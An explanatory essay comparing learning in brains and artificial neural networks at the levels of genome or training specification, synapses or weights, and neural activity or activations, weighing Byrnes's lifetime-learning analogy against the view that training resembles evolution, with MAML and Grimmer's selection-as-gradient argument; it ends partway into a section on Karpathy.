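# Learning in brains and in artificial neural networks, compared at the levels of specification, stored connections and activity

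## Three levels at which learning can be described

Brains and artificial neural networks both learn largely by changing how strongly their units affect one another. The likeness is partly deliberate. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt publicised the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting the strength of its own connections. But the likeness is loose, and in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) the historian of science Matthew Cobb calls the McCulloch and Pitts picture "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems.

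People disagree about what the training of a modern neural network corresponds to in biology. Some compare it to the learning an animal does in its lifetime, some to evolution, and some to a mixture of the two, while others think the comparison fails altogether. Distinguishing three levels makes the dispute easier to follow: what specifies a learner, what the learner stores, and what is active in it at a given moment. In an animal, these are the genome, the synapses and the firing of neurons. In a language model, a network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, they are the training specification, the weights and the activations.

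### The parts of a brain and of a network

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells. When its inputs excite it enough, it fires, sending an electrical pulse down a long fiber called the axon. The branches at the end of the axon then release molecules called neurotransmitters, which make the next neurons either more or less likely to fire. The junction where this happens is called a synapse, and a stronger synapse has a larger effect on the receiving neuron. The human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine.

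Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, describes the genome, an animal's complete DNA, as providing a set of rules for wiring the brain. The genome can fix almost every connection in a worm with 302 neurons, but a human genome is far too small to list the connections of a human brain.

An artificial unit is much simpler than a neuron. It multiplies each input by the weight of that connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. Antikythera's *Learning* describes a common choice of function, which turns any negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged, much as a neuron's firing rate can't be negative. Suppose a unit receives the inputs 0.5 and 2.0 through weights of 0.8 and −0.1. The sum is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the unit's activation is 0.2. Different inputs would change the activation but not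 the weights. If the second weight were −0.3 instead, the same inputs would give a sum of −0.2, and the activation would be zero. A large model has billions of weights, which are numbers used in calculations on ordinary chips rather than physical wires.

The weights come from training. A language model starts pre-training, its first and longest stage, with random weights. The training program feeds it a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The program then scores the prediction with a number called the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.02 gives a loss of about 3.9, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every weight in the network, how the loss would change if that weight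 went up slightly. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *L* is the loss and *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. Real training programs follow the same outline, but they average the loss over many passages before each step and adjust the step sizes in various ways. The program repeats the procedure over an enormous body of text, and no engineer chooses the value of any particular weight.

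### What each level holds

| | What it holds | What changes it | How fast | How long it lasts | Does a successor get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Genome** | Rules for growing and wiring a brain | Mutation and natural selection | Over generations | The animal's whole life, and longer in its descendants | Yes; each parent passes on half |
| **Training specification** | Architecture, objective, learning rule, rule for the starting weights, choice of data | Engineers | Between training runs | As long as someone keeps the files | Yes, usually with edits |
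| **Synapses** | Which neurons connect, and how strongly | Development, then experience | Seconds to weeks | Minutes to a lifetime | No |
| **Weights** | How strongly each unit affects others | Gradient descent | One small step at a time | Until someone trains the model again | Yes, if engineers copy them |
| **Neural activity** | Which neurons are firing, and how fast | The senses and other neurons | Milliseconds | Mostly moments | No |
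| **Activations** | The momentary value of every unit | The current input | Anew for each token | At most as long as the current input | No |

Brains and artificial networks differ most plainly in how learning is inherited. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that in most species everything a generation learned is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information forward. Humans are a partial exception because they pass on some of what they know through culture, but each child still has to build its own synapses from speech, writing and example. Engineers, by contrast, can copy a weight file exactly and start the next model from it. Zador notes that this reuse, called transfer learning, typically carries over all or a large share of a network's connections.

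The stored level also starts out differently. A language model's weights are random when pre-training begins, whereas an animal's synapses already have a great deal of structure at birth, laid down during development under the genome's rules. Zador's example is the map of space in the rat hippocampus, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory. Cells that respond to particular places appear the first time a rat pup explores an open space outside the nest. The tendency to form such a map is innate, but its content comes from the place the pup is in. The strength of a synapse in an adult brain may therefore be due to the animal's ancestry, its own experience, or both, and examining the synapse may not show which.

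The levels also interact. In a brain, activity constantly alters synapses during ordinary use, whereas in a language model as companies usually deploy it, activations change but the weights stay as training left them. Some brain processes are also hard to classify as either activity or storage. Neuromodulators, for example, are chemicals that spread across whole regions and change how neurons respond. They act over seconds to minutes, and the neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine that "you would have no idea where to put that in a neural network." The three levels are a rough classification, but they are enough to show which comparison someone is making.

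Neither a genome nor a piece of training code contains the experience from which the learner will learn. A human genome contains no English, for example. Training code specifies which collection of text to use and how to draw on it, but the text is stored elsewhere, and without it the model would learn nothing. A genome does, however, reflect what happened to earlier generations. Mice react defensively to a shape that looms overhead, a response Zador attributes to evolution. Training code similarly reflects what its engineers knew about which designs work.

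### A child and a language model meet a new word

In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a child who has never heard the word "ski" and then hears that Susie learned to ski last winter, that people ski on tall mountains with lots of snow, and that somebody saw Susie ski fast down one of them. They note that the child might well infer from these three sentences that skiing is a winter activity that involves sliding downhill. A language model already knows "ski", so they replace it with an invented word, "dax", and leave the sentences otherwise unchanged.

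Activity changes at once in both learners. The sounds set off patterns of firing in the child's brain, and the sentences set the values of the model's units, which affect what it predicts next. Wang and colleagues tested how well Meta's Llama-3 8B model can learn words this way. They gave it four sentences for each of four disguised words, then a further sentence, and checked which of the four sets made the further sentence most probable. The model was right 71% of the time on sentences from speech to children and 78% of the time on a broader collection, compared with 25% for guessing. The disguised words were real English ones, so the result is better evidence that the model can attach a new label to a familiar use than that it can learn a new concept.

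No weights changed during that test. This is in-context learning, and it depends on the example sentences still being in the model's input. In a new conversation without them, the model processes "dax" as it did before it was given the examples.

In the child, however, the same few seconds of activity can leave a trace. *Remembering New Words* (Wojcik, 2013) describes a well-known experiment by Carey and Bartlett in which an adult said to three-year-olds in passing, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." Seven to ten days later, eight of the 19 children could pick out what "chromium" referred to among nine objects, when guessing would have produced about two. Whatever that single remark left behind had lasted a week or more, and the obvious place for it is the synapses.

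Children guess a new word's meaning quickly and accurately, as *Prior Exposure and Toddlers’ Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* notes, but guessing is only the beginning of learning the word. Wojcik reports a study by Vlach and Sandhofer in which about 70% of three-year-olds understood a new word immediately after hearing it, just over 30% did a week later, and just over 10% did after a month. When the experimenter shook the object being named, repeated its name and had the children say it, just over 60% still knew the word after a month.

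The brain seems to store what it learns in stages. *EPS mid-career prize* (Gaskell, 2024) reviews experiments, mostly on adults, with invented words such as "cathedruke". Soon after training, people recognised the new word almost perfectly, but it did not yet slow their recognition of "cathedral", as a similar word they already knew well would. It did when they were tested again a week later. In another experiment, the slowing appeared after 12 hours if people had slept in between, but not if they had stayed awake. Gaskell proposes that the hippocampus records a new word quickly, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, takes it in slowly, with help from sleep. This gradual process is called consolidation. Children aged eight to ten show similar delays, though there is less evidence on toddlers.

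The model could store "dax" too, but someone would have to arrange it. A company might save the conversation and include it in later training, and gradient descent would then work the word into the weights. This tends to be slow, for a reason Gaskell gives in discussing his own network model of spoken-word recognition. Drilling a trained network on just one new word changes its weights rapidly and damages other words that depend on them, a failure known as catastrophic interference. Training therefore mixes new material with old and changes the weights in small steps. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, followed individual words through the training of small models on 24 million words of speech to children and found that knowledge of each word built up gradually.

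Neither the child's DNA sequence nor the model's training specification changes during this. The difference is at the level of stored connections, where a few sentences may alter the child's synapses without further intervention, but the model's weights don't change until another round of training.

### Two meanings of "learning"

Learning in brains and in artificial neural networks is hard to compare partly because, as Zador observes, machine learning and neuroscience use the word "learning" for different things. In machine learning it means extracting statistical regularities from data and encoding them in a network's parameters, mostly its weights. In neuroscience and psychology it means a long-lasting change in behaviour that results from the individual's own experience.

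The two definitions overlap, but they differ in important cases. The wiring of the retina reflects regularities in the visual world, but neuroscientists do not usually say that an animal learned it, because the wiring rules came from the genome and did not depend on anything the animal saw. Engineers would call the same structure learned if a network acquired it by gradient descent. Zador adds that "lifetime" and "experience" have no clear meaning for an artificial network, so one cannot simply apply the neuroscientist's definition to it. He concludes that training must accomplish in a network what evolution and individual learning accomplish together in animals.

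In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged, so it is not learning in the machine-learning sense that Zador gives. Its effects disappear when the input is gone, so it is hardly learning in the neuroscientist's sense either. It is still called learning because performance on a task improves. Naming the process is therefore safer than saying that a system "learns". "Within-lifetime learning" is lasting change in an animal through its own experience, "pre-training" is the long first stage of setting a model's weights, and "in-context learning" is what the model did with "dax".

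### How these levels differ from Marr's

In 1982 the computational neuroscientist David Marr proposed another set of three levels, now well known in cognitive science, for explaining an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be; the algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures it uses; the implementational level concerns how physical parts carry those procedures out. Marr used the example of a cash register, which the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarizes. The computational level is the theory of addition, the algorithmic level is a procedure such as adding the least significant digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds nine, and the implementational level is the wires and transistors. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*,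 had distinguished four levels, with the choice of mechanisms separate from the hardware.

Marr's levels all describe the same machine, whereas the genome, the synapses and the firing of neurons are different things, and each can change while another stays the same. The two schemes therefore do not correspond level for level. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's scheme to language models. They place both the weights and the units at the implementation level, and the training objective, which is part of the training specification, at the computational level.

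An example from Ku and colleagues shows how Marr's scheme is useful. When researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29. The proposed explanation is that the model's objective is to predict text, and "30" is more common in text than "29". This explanation is at the computational level, and researchers can give it without examining the network's internals. It does not settle whether the weights that produce the error are more like a genome or more like synapses, which is a question about how parts of a network correspond to parts of an organism.

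### Three tests of a proposed correspondence

Intuition alone does not settle that question, as two online essays show. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* matches the human genome with a repository of training code, and within-lifetime learning with training. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* matches DNA with a network's weights, and evolution with the training loop. Both sets of pairings seem reasonable at first, but they cannot both be right about the genome in the same sense. Three tests help to judge such pairings.

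One way to compare the causal roles of weights, synapses and genomes is to consider what happens when each is changed. Changing a weight directly alters how one unit affects another, and changing a synapse does the same for neurons. Changing the genome of a fertilised egg alters the rules by which a brain will grow, and behaviour changes only after the brain has grown.

**Do they have comparable timescales and persistence?** It is more useful to compare what outlasts what than to compare times in seconds, because chips, neurons and species run at such different speeds. For each thing being compared, we can ask whether it stays fixed while the learner acts, whether it survives the end of a conversation or the death of the animal, and whether a successor starts with it.

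A level in the brain and its counterpart in an artificial network should hold similar amounts of information relative to the other levels of the same learner. A genome holds little information compared with the wiring it helps to produce, so its counterpart should hold little compared with the network's stored connections. File size can be a misleading measure of this information, because a network with random weights has learned nothing but takes up as much disk space as the same network after training.

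A biological feature and a network feature can correspond by one criterion but not by another. Weights resemble synapses in that both shape each response, but engineers can pass weights on intact, and no animal can do that with its synapses. Weights are more like a genome in how they are inherited, although a genome doesn't act on signals as weights do. People who agree on all the facts may therefore still pair these features differently, depending on whether they care more about what drives behaviour or what gets passed on.

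## The view that training a network is like learning within a lifetime

The simplest way to compare a network with a brain is to match the network's training to everything an animal learns after birth. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, described this comparison in 2021 in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can learn and reason about as widely as a person. Byrnes's example is a network that learns to play the video game Pac-Man by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

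| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The human genome | A repository with all the code for training and running the Pac-Man agent |
| Within-lifetime learning | Training the agent |
| How an adult human thinks and acts | The trained agent |
| Evolution | Perhaps an automated search over a few settings, such as the number of layers |

Byrnes calls this the "genome = code" analogy. The 2021 table had no row for evolution, because engineers write the training code deliberately and so take evolution's place. The last row, which matches evolution with a search that researchers may or may not have run, comes from a later version that he repeated in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025).

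There are good reasons to compare training a network to learning within a lifetime. A genome and a code repository are both short compared with what they produce, and neither acts directly on what the learner sees or hears. Experience changes synapses as training data changes weights, and the resulting connections then shape everything the learner does. The comparison is weaker on inheritance, because weights, unlike synapses, can pass to a successor.

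### A brain that mostly learns from scratch

The table works only if most of what an adult knows comes from experience, as Byrnes thinks it does. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of a series he revised in January 2026, he proposes that over 90% of the human brain by volume starts out useless to the animal and becomes useful only by learning. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex and striatum, which together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, which adds about 10%. He calls the hypothalamus and brainstem, which work from birth, the Steering Subsystem.

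Learning from scratch doesn't require a blank slate. On Byrnes's account, the genome still specifies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns and at what age. Engineers make the same kinds of choices before they train a network. These choices give the network an inductive bias, meaning it learns some patterns more easily than others, but it still has to learn them from data.

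*Two subsystems*, another part of the series, describes the Steering Subsystem using the programmers' term "business logic", which means code that handles specific practical requirements, such as which tax form to attach for a company in California. The biological equivalents are rules like getting goosebumps when cold or, in mice, reacting defensively to a looming shape. Byrnes argues that the genome could not attach the defensive reaction to cells in the visual cortex, because the cortex works out its own categories and nothing fixes in advance which cells will respond to looming shapes. The brainstem therefore needs its own simple visual system, and it has one in the superior colliculus.

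The Steering Subsystem also sends the rewards that train the rest of the brain. Byrnes suggests that a human cortex and a squirrel cortex run roughly similar learning algorithms but end up with different skills, largely because the human brainstem rewards things like social status, while the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. He admits this is oversimplified, but something similar happens in machine learning, where one algorithm can learn chess or Go depending on the rewards and data it receives.

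As evidence for this division, Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control a newborn's eye, face, head and limb movements and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. He also points out that the cortex has a fairly similar structure throughout, although different areas handle vision, language and planning. A general learning algorithm that receives different inputs in different places would explain this. However, evidence from infants is hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has already been awake for about four million seconds, learning may begin in the womb, and experimenters often can't tell which part of the brain produced a movement. Byrnes says he isn't sure whether his hypothesis is mainstream.

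Byrnes and Zador also seem to differ about the starting state. Zador emphasises how much structure development gives an animal's synapses before birth, whereas Byrnes thinks that in the cortex the genome sets the large-scale wiring and leaves the adjustable values random. Zador's example of rat pups could support either account, because place cells that appear on a pup's first outing might reflect detailed prior wiring or very fast learning.

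### Rewards as the genome's main contribution

A genome that leaves most knowledge to experience can still strongly influence what an animal learns. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, suspects that much of the genome's contribution lies in guiding learning. In an essay for Asterisk, he writes that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored training signals, the losses that learning reduces or the rewards it increases. A language model in pre-training has one simple signal, its success at predicting the next token. Marblestone proposes that evolution built many signals into the brain, suited to particular regions and to the animal's way of life. A reward for surviving or reproducing would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so animals get intermediate rewards for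 eating, keeping warm, playing and exploring.

Rewards also take little information to specify. In his interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarks that a reward function can be a single line of Python, so a thousand of them would take up little space. This would help explain how a small genome can have such a large effect on what a big brain ends up knowing.

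This idea has to explain why people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, since no gene can refer to scientists. Marblestone adopts Byrnes's solution, which he explains with the example of spiders. An innate circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark skitters towards them. Another circuit, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict that flinch from whatever the cortex is representing at the time. Cortical cells that represent the concept of a spider are good predictors, so the circuit comes to rely on them. Hearing "there's a spider on your back" is then enough to trigger the reaction. The genome has to specify only the flinch and the predictor, because the person learns the concept of a spider from experience. Byrnes calls these learned predictors Thought Assessors, and he thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them, each tied to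 a different innate signal.

Marblestone's main evidence comes from counting types of brain cell. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone reasons that innate circuits need distinctive cells because particular neurons must recognise one another by their surface molecules to connect without learning. The cortex repeats a small set of types, much as layers can be added to a network with hardly any extra code. This evidence is indirect. He concedes that nobody knows how all these cells connect or exactly what they do, and regions that control the heart and hormones might need many cell types even if they had nothing to do with rewards.

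Songbirds provide more direct evidence that brains contain specialised training signals. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Marblestone describes dopamine neurons that respond to whether each note was closer to or further from the remembered song, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of a learning centre. These findings make it plausible that brains have many rewards, but they do not show how much of the genome specifies them, and Marblestone calls his broader view a hunch.

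In 2019 Blake Richards and other neuroscientists made a related proposal about how to explain brains. They suggested describing a brain circuit by its objective, learning rule and architecture, as one would describe an artificial network. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in the same year that these can be stated briefly, while the connections that result from learning cannot. Their argument fits Byrnes's table, because the short description would correspond to the code in an artificial network and largely to the genome in an animal.

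### Byrnes's argument against the evolution analogy

Byrnes wrote his 2021 essay because many people working on AI safety compared training with evolution instead. He was careful to define what he was rejecting, and he gave the evolution analogy three ingredients:

- Engineers run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, which searches automatically for an inner algorithm, the trained network.
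- The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, so the engineers don't understand how the inner one works or even how it manages to learn.
- The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, and it can answer a question without any help from the outer one.

Human evolution has all three ingredients. Natural selection designed the brain without anyone's help, and a person can work on a hard problem without further generations of selection. Byrnes expected AGI to have at most two.

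His main doubt was whether automated search is a good way to design learning algorithms. He argued that search is good at producing algorithms that need little computing power but are too complicated for people to write, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, he said, can run for weeks on a supercomputer but depend on a few simple principles that people can work out. He also noted that engineers design flying machines by studying wings and aerodynamics, not by breeding machines over many generations.

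Commenters on the essay disputed both points. One replied that machine learning already relies on automated search far more than other engineering does, so the history of flight is a poor guide. Another cited a 2021 study by Co-Reyes and colleagues in which an evolutionary search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method of learning to predict future rewards. Byrnes answered that, by his estimate, the search had contributed at most 104 bits of information to a program that otherwise consisted of probably thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also chosen a search space that included the known methods.

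He then divided the possibilities into five cases, according to how a system comes to understand things it has never met before.

| Case | How the system builds new understanding | Byrnes's assessment in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | The outer algorithm keeps running during use and goes on editing the inner one | Likely, and how people learn within a lifetime |
| **2** | The inner algorithm learns everything from nothing; the outer one then edits it and starts it again | How evolution produced the brain, but too slow for engineers |
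| **3** | As in Case 2, but most restarts keep the knowledge gained so far | Possible, but people would have to design the store of knowledge |
| **4** | People supply the starting knowledge, and the inner algorithm extends it | Possible, with the same need for human design |
| **5** | The outer algorithm supplies the starting knowledge, and the inner one extends it without limit | Unlikely, though he thought this the weakest part of his argument |

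In Case 2, each run would have to last long enough for the system to acquire common sense from nothing, which Byrnes guessed would take weeks or months at least. A search that completes only a few dozen runs cannot design much. Engineers would study each failure and fix it themselves, so the process would no longer resemble evolution. Cases 3 and 4 also require too much human design to resemble evolution. The serious candidates are a system that keeps changing its weights during use and one that learns everything it still needs through its activations. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model Byrnes had in mind, had some of what Case 5 requires.

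Byrnes's chief objection to Case 5 is that engineers would have to solve the same problem twice. Suppose a system has learned that demand curves usually slope downwards, and is then given text reporting that many studies find no unemployment from minimum wages. During training, gradient descent can alter the weights until the system has a more nuanced view. After training, the system has to work out the same view in its activations, using a completely different process that no engineer designed, whereas a person would use the same process both times.

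He also thought that training that rewards knowledge may not reward the ability to learn, because a system that already knows the biology when it starts a biology quiz has little to gain from learning to read the textbook. In his view, evolution avoided this problem because the genome has too little room for knowledge of the world.

Byrnes thinks learning is part of thinking, which is a stronger claim than that adults continue to learn. When someone works on a hard question for ten minutes, what they learn in the first five may be essential to the next five, and without it they would be like an amnesiac. This is convincing for a task such as mastering a new subject, but less clear for quick thoughts. Byrnes says that people can make sense of a banana hat the first time they see one by combining ideas they already have, with no change to their synapses. One commenter suggested that if sleep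 consolidates the day's experiences into synapses, learning during the day may depend less on changing them. Gaskell's work on new words only partly supports this, because in his account the hippocampus records a word quickly.

### Frozen weights

The main difficulty for the lifetime view is that companies usually stop training a model before people use it. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. On the lifetime view, the trained model would correspond to an adult who can no longer form lasting memories.

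The best reply is that freezing a network is a decision about how to use it, whereas the comparison is about how it learns. Training changes the weights in response to data, whatever a company does with them later. Byrnes made roughly this argument in the comments on his 2021 essay. He compared GPT-3's training with the editing of synapses, and its processing of a particular input with what a brain does from moment to moment without editing them. He added that people would need a better working memory for the match to be close. This reply supports the second row of his table but weakens the third, because a frozen model corresponds to only part of what an adult does. In his 2025 essay he wrote that trained AGIs, like adult humans, "never stop learning new things". The table therefore describes the systems he expects better than it describes most language models in use today.

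Some people think a model could make up for frozen weights by keeping notes. In 2021 a commenter proposed giving models an external memory, so that they could learn linear algebra by editing the memory instead of the weights. Byrnes replied that someone who starts a job repairing bicycles soon knows thousands of connected facts about how chains look, move and feel, and recalls the right one when they need it. He doubted that notes could work like that, because the more there are, the harder it is to find the relevant ones.

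Byrnes returned to this in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He imagines a language model trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks as input. He predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Each time the model produces a token, its input passes through a fixed number of layers, and he thinks that is too few steps to get from knowing nothing about matrices to understanding eigenvectors, which depend on them. He thinks writing notes wouldn't help, because the model would understand its notes no better than the textbooks.

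Byrnes's critics in the same discussion replied that a model could write itself a simple explanation of a matrix, process it quickly in its early layers, and build on that. The stored activations from earlier text might then serve the same purpose as updated weights. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment that would test his prediction. Another commenter pointed to a method from the company Sakana, in which a second network reads a document and immediately generates a small set of changes to a language model's weights. Byrnes didn't think this qualified as "real" continual learning.

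### How the 2021 expectations have held up

Some of what Byrnes expected in 2021 has held up well. People, not an automated search, devised the Transformer architecture and the training methods behind GPT-style models. Adding new knowledge to a deployed model's weights still generally takes another round of training, and researchers treat learning during use as an open problem. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that they largely approach it as a matter of managing what is in the model's input.

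He seems to have underestimated how much a frozen model could do with its input. He wrote that GPT-3 could do "some amount of figuring things out", and he expected engineers to have trouble getting much more. By 2025 he was describing models that had practised step-by-step reasoning on problems with known answers and had then improved on new problems in science and mathematics. The conflict of incentives was also less of an obstacle than he feared. Most documents contain names and details that no prior knowledge could supply, so learning to use what it has just read helps a model predict text. The "dax" experiment is a small example of this. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that models that keep notes will become quite useful learners over 2026 and 2027, but it also reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, gives irrelevant notes too much weight.

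Byrnes's larger forecast is still disputed. In 2021 he doubted that any successor to GPT-3 would lead to AGI, and Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, describes him as arguing that language models will plateau before they become truly dangerous. No plateau has appeared yet. In March 2026 Byrnes argued that these models were still poor at inventing new concepts and said mathematicians seemed to agree, but AI has since advanced so quickly in mathematics that this evidence is already dated. Others expect the missing ability to arrive soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying there is some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", and reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026.

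Byrnes wrote in 2021 that if GPT-style models reached AGI, he expected it to be because someone had found a way to keep updating their weights during use. That would be Case 1, which he considers most like human learning. Either this forecast or the table could be wrong without the other being wrong.

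## The view that training a network is like evolution

Frozen weights are awkward for anyone who compares training with a lifetime of learning, but they are what one would expect if training resembles evolution. An animal's genome also stays the same while the animal learns. A post on the forum LessWrong, *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, sets out the comparison like this:

| Human | Trained model |
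|---|---|
| DNA | Weights |
| Development, which turns DNA into a grown human | Network architecture (with a question mark in the original) |
| Evolution | Training loop |
| Evolutionary pressure | The loss function, or perhaps its gradient |
| What a person knows | The model's internal representation of the conversation so far |

The post begins with a friend's remark that children learn language from far less data than ChatGPT did. Its author thought this was the wrong comparison and, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, doubted that children really learn language from what they hear. A child is probably born with strong expectations about what any language is like, and hearing English or German only teaches the child how that language differs from others. Evolution built up those expectations over many generations, because ancestors who misunderstood instructions, such as which mushrooms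 to avoid, were less likely to survive.

On this view, ChatGPT's training text corresponds to the experience of a child's ancestors, and "earlier in life" corresponds to "earlier in the conversation", so a comparison of ChatGPT's learning with a child's should test how well it uses what the user told it many messages ago. For "dax", we would compare the few sentences in the model's input with the few sentences the child hears, and we would not count the pre-training text as part of the model's own experience.

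If training is like evolution, according to the post, then ChatGPT knows that Lincoln was a US president in the way that a child knows to pull a hand away from a hot oven. The only things it knows in the way that people know about Lincoln are those the user has told it. The author also thought it would be unsurprising if ChatGPT learned poorly, since training had probably put little direct pressure on it to learn well.

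### A slow search for a fast learner

A better argument for the table is that evolution and training can both be an outer loop, a slow search that produces a system that adapts quickly in its own inner loop. Machine learning researchers call this arrangement meta-learning, or learning to learn. The argument doesn't depend on how much of language is innate.

Suppose each task is to fit a curve of the form *y = A* sin(*x* + *φ*) from only a few points, where the height *A* and the shift *φ* differ from task to task. A network that can't change during a task can do no better than predict an average of all the curves. If the network can change and is already biased towards sine waves, it only has to find the one that fits the points.

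In 2017 Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced a method called MAML that trains networks for this. Let *θ* stand for a network's starting weights and *L*<sub>T</sub> for its error on task *T*. The inner loop starts from *θ* and takes one or more steps of ordinary gradient descent on the task, which gives the adapted weights *θ′*<sub>T</sub>. The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights to make the error after those steps as low as possible, averaged over tasks:

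$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_T\left[L_T(\theta'_T)\right]$$

The starting weights don't need to fit any particular curve. They need to be a good place to start from, whichever curve comes up.

Fernando and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, used the same problem but with simulated evolution as the outer loop. Each network inherited starting weights with random mutations, learned some sine waves by gradient descent, and was more likely to reproduce if its error afterwards was low. Its offspring inherited its starting weights, not the weights it had learned. The evolved networks produced sine-like curves before learning anything, and they fitted a new curve faster than a network that had been trained only to predict sine waves. Evolution and MAML performed comparably well, but MAML needed less data.

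The title refers to an idea James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. If the quickest learners leave the most descendants, a species can learn something more easily over generations, even though no animal inherits what its parents learned.

These experiments show that either gradient descent or natural selection can serve as the outer loop. In both versions the inner loop changed the network's weights, but a language model in use has to adapt through its activations. Pre-training can favour that kind of adaptation too, because the activations start afresh with each passage and a model that can use what it has just read predicts the rest of the passage better. On this account, pre-training is the outer loop and reading a passage is the inner loop.

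### Natural selection as a noisy gradient method

Natural selection calculates no gradients, so its likeness to training could still be superficial. The philosopher Grimmer (2026), in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, argues that the likeness is exact under certain assumptions. He derives this rule for how a lineage changes from one generation to the next:

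$$\phi_{g+1} = \phi_g + \sigma_g^2 \, \nabla \log F(\phi_g) + \text{noise}$$

Here *φ*<sub>g</sub> is the average genotype in generation *g*, and *F* is fitness, which combines survival and reproduction. The genetic variation in the population, *σ*<sub>g</sub>², takes the place of the learning rate. The noise arises because the simulation follows a randomly chosen part of the population. Apart from the noise, this is gradient descent with the sign reversed, because it increases fitness instead of reducing loss. The derivation assumes asexual reproduction, a genotype made of continuous numbers, and little variation at any one time, so the equation describes an idealised lineage better than it describes human ancestors.

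Grimmer then asks what selection would favour in a species of bird whose predators differ from one generation to the next. A young bird faces a series of attacks, and each time it fails to identify the predator it has a probability *ε* of dying. If *ε* is 0.1, a bird that fails five times before it has learned its predators survives childhood with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A slower bird that fails 20 times has only a 12% chance, even if it ends up just as skilled. The logarithm of fitness is a sum over the whole of childhood:

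$$\log F = \sum_{n} \log(1 - \varepsilon f_n)$$

where *f*<sub>n</sub> is the probability of failing at attack *n*. Engineers had already arrived at a sum of this form in MAML++, a version of MAML that scores the learner after every step instead of only at the end.

A language model's loss on a passage is also a sum of logarithms, one for each token, and mistakes near the beginning count as much as mistakes near the end. This fits the post's table, with a passage in place of a childhood. Grimmer, however, treats one ordinary training run as one lifetime, and evolution as an outer loop that restarts training many times, changing the starting weights and the learning algorithm between runs. He objects that in standard training, engineers have simply decided that knowledge should come from experience, and he wants an evolutionary outer loop to determine how much should be innate. His mathematics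 therefore supports the comparison between selection and gradient methods, but not the claim that pre-training corresponds to evolution.

One of Grimmer's estimates is more favourable to the post. It assumes an unbroken line of parents and children over 100,000 years, with 20,000 words heard each day, which comes to 730 billion words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. The post raises the possibility that ChatGPT needed more data than human evolution did, and by this count the amounts are at least comparable. However, the words ancestors heard could affect the genome only by influencing who survived and reproduced, while every token of training text can directly affect the weights.

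Experiments that evolve learners from the beginning are mostly small. In an early example, *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers evolved mechanisms by which single-layer networks could learn. His artificial genome specified how to learn, so it was more like training code than trained weights. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, studied how selection could build useful structure into networks before they learn. The journal eLife assessed the work as useful but the evidence as incomplete.

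### Karpathy's "crappy evolution"

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, made a looser comparison in October 2025. He responded to Patel's interview with the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton in a blog post, *Animals vs Ghosts*, and then explained his thinking to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

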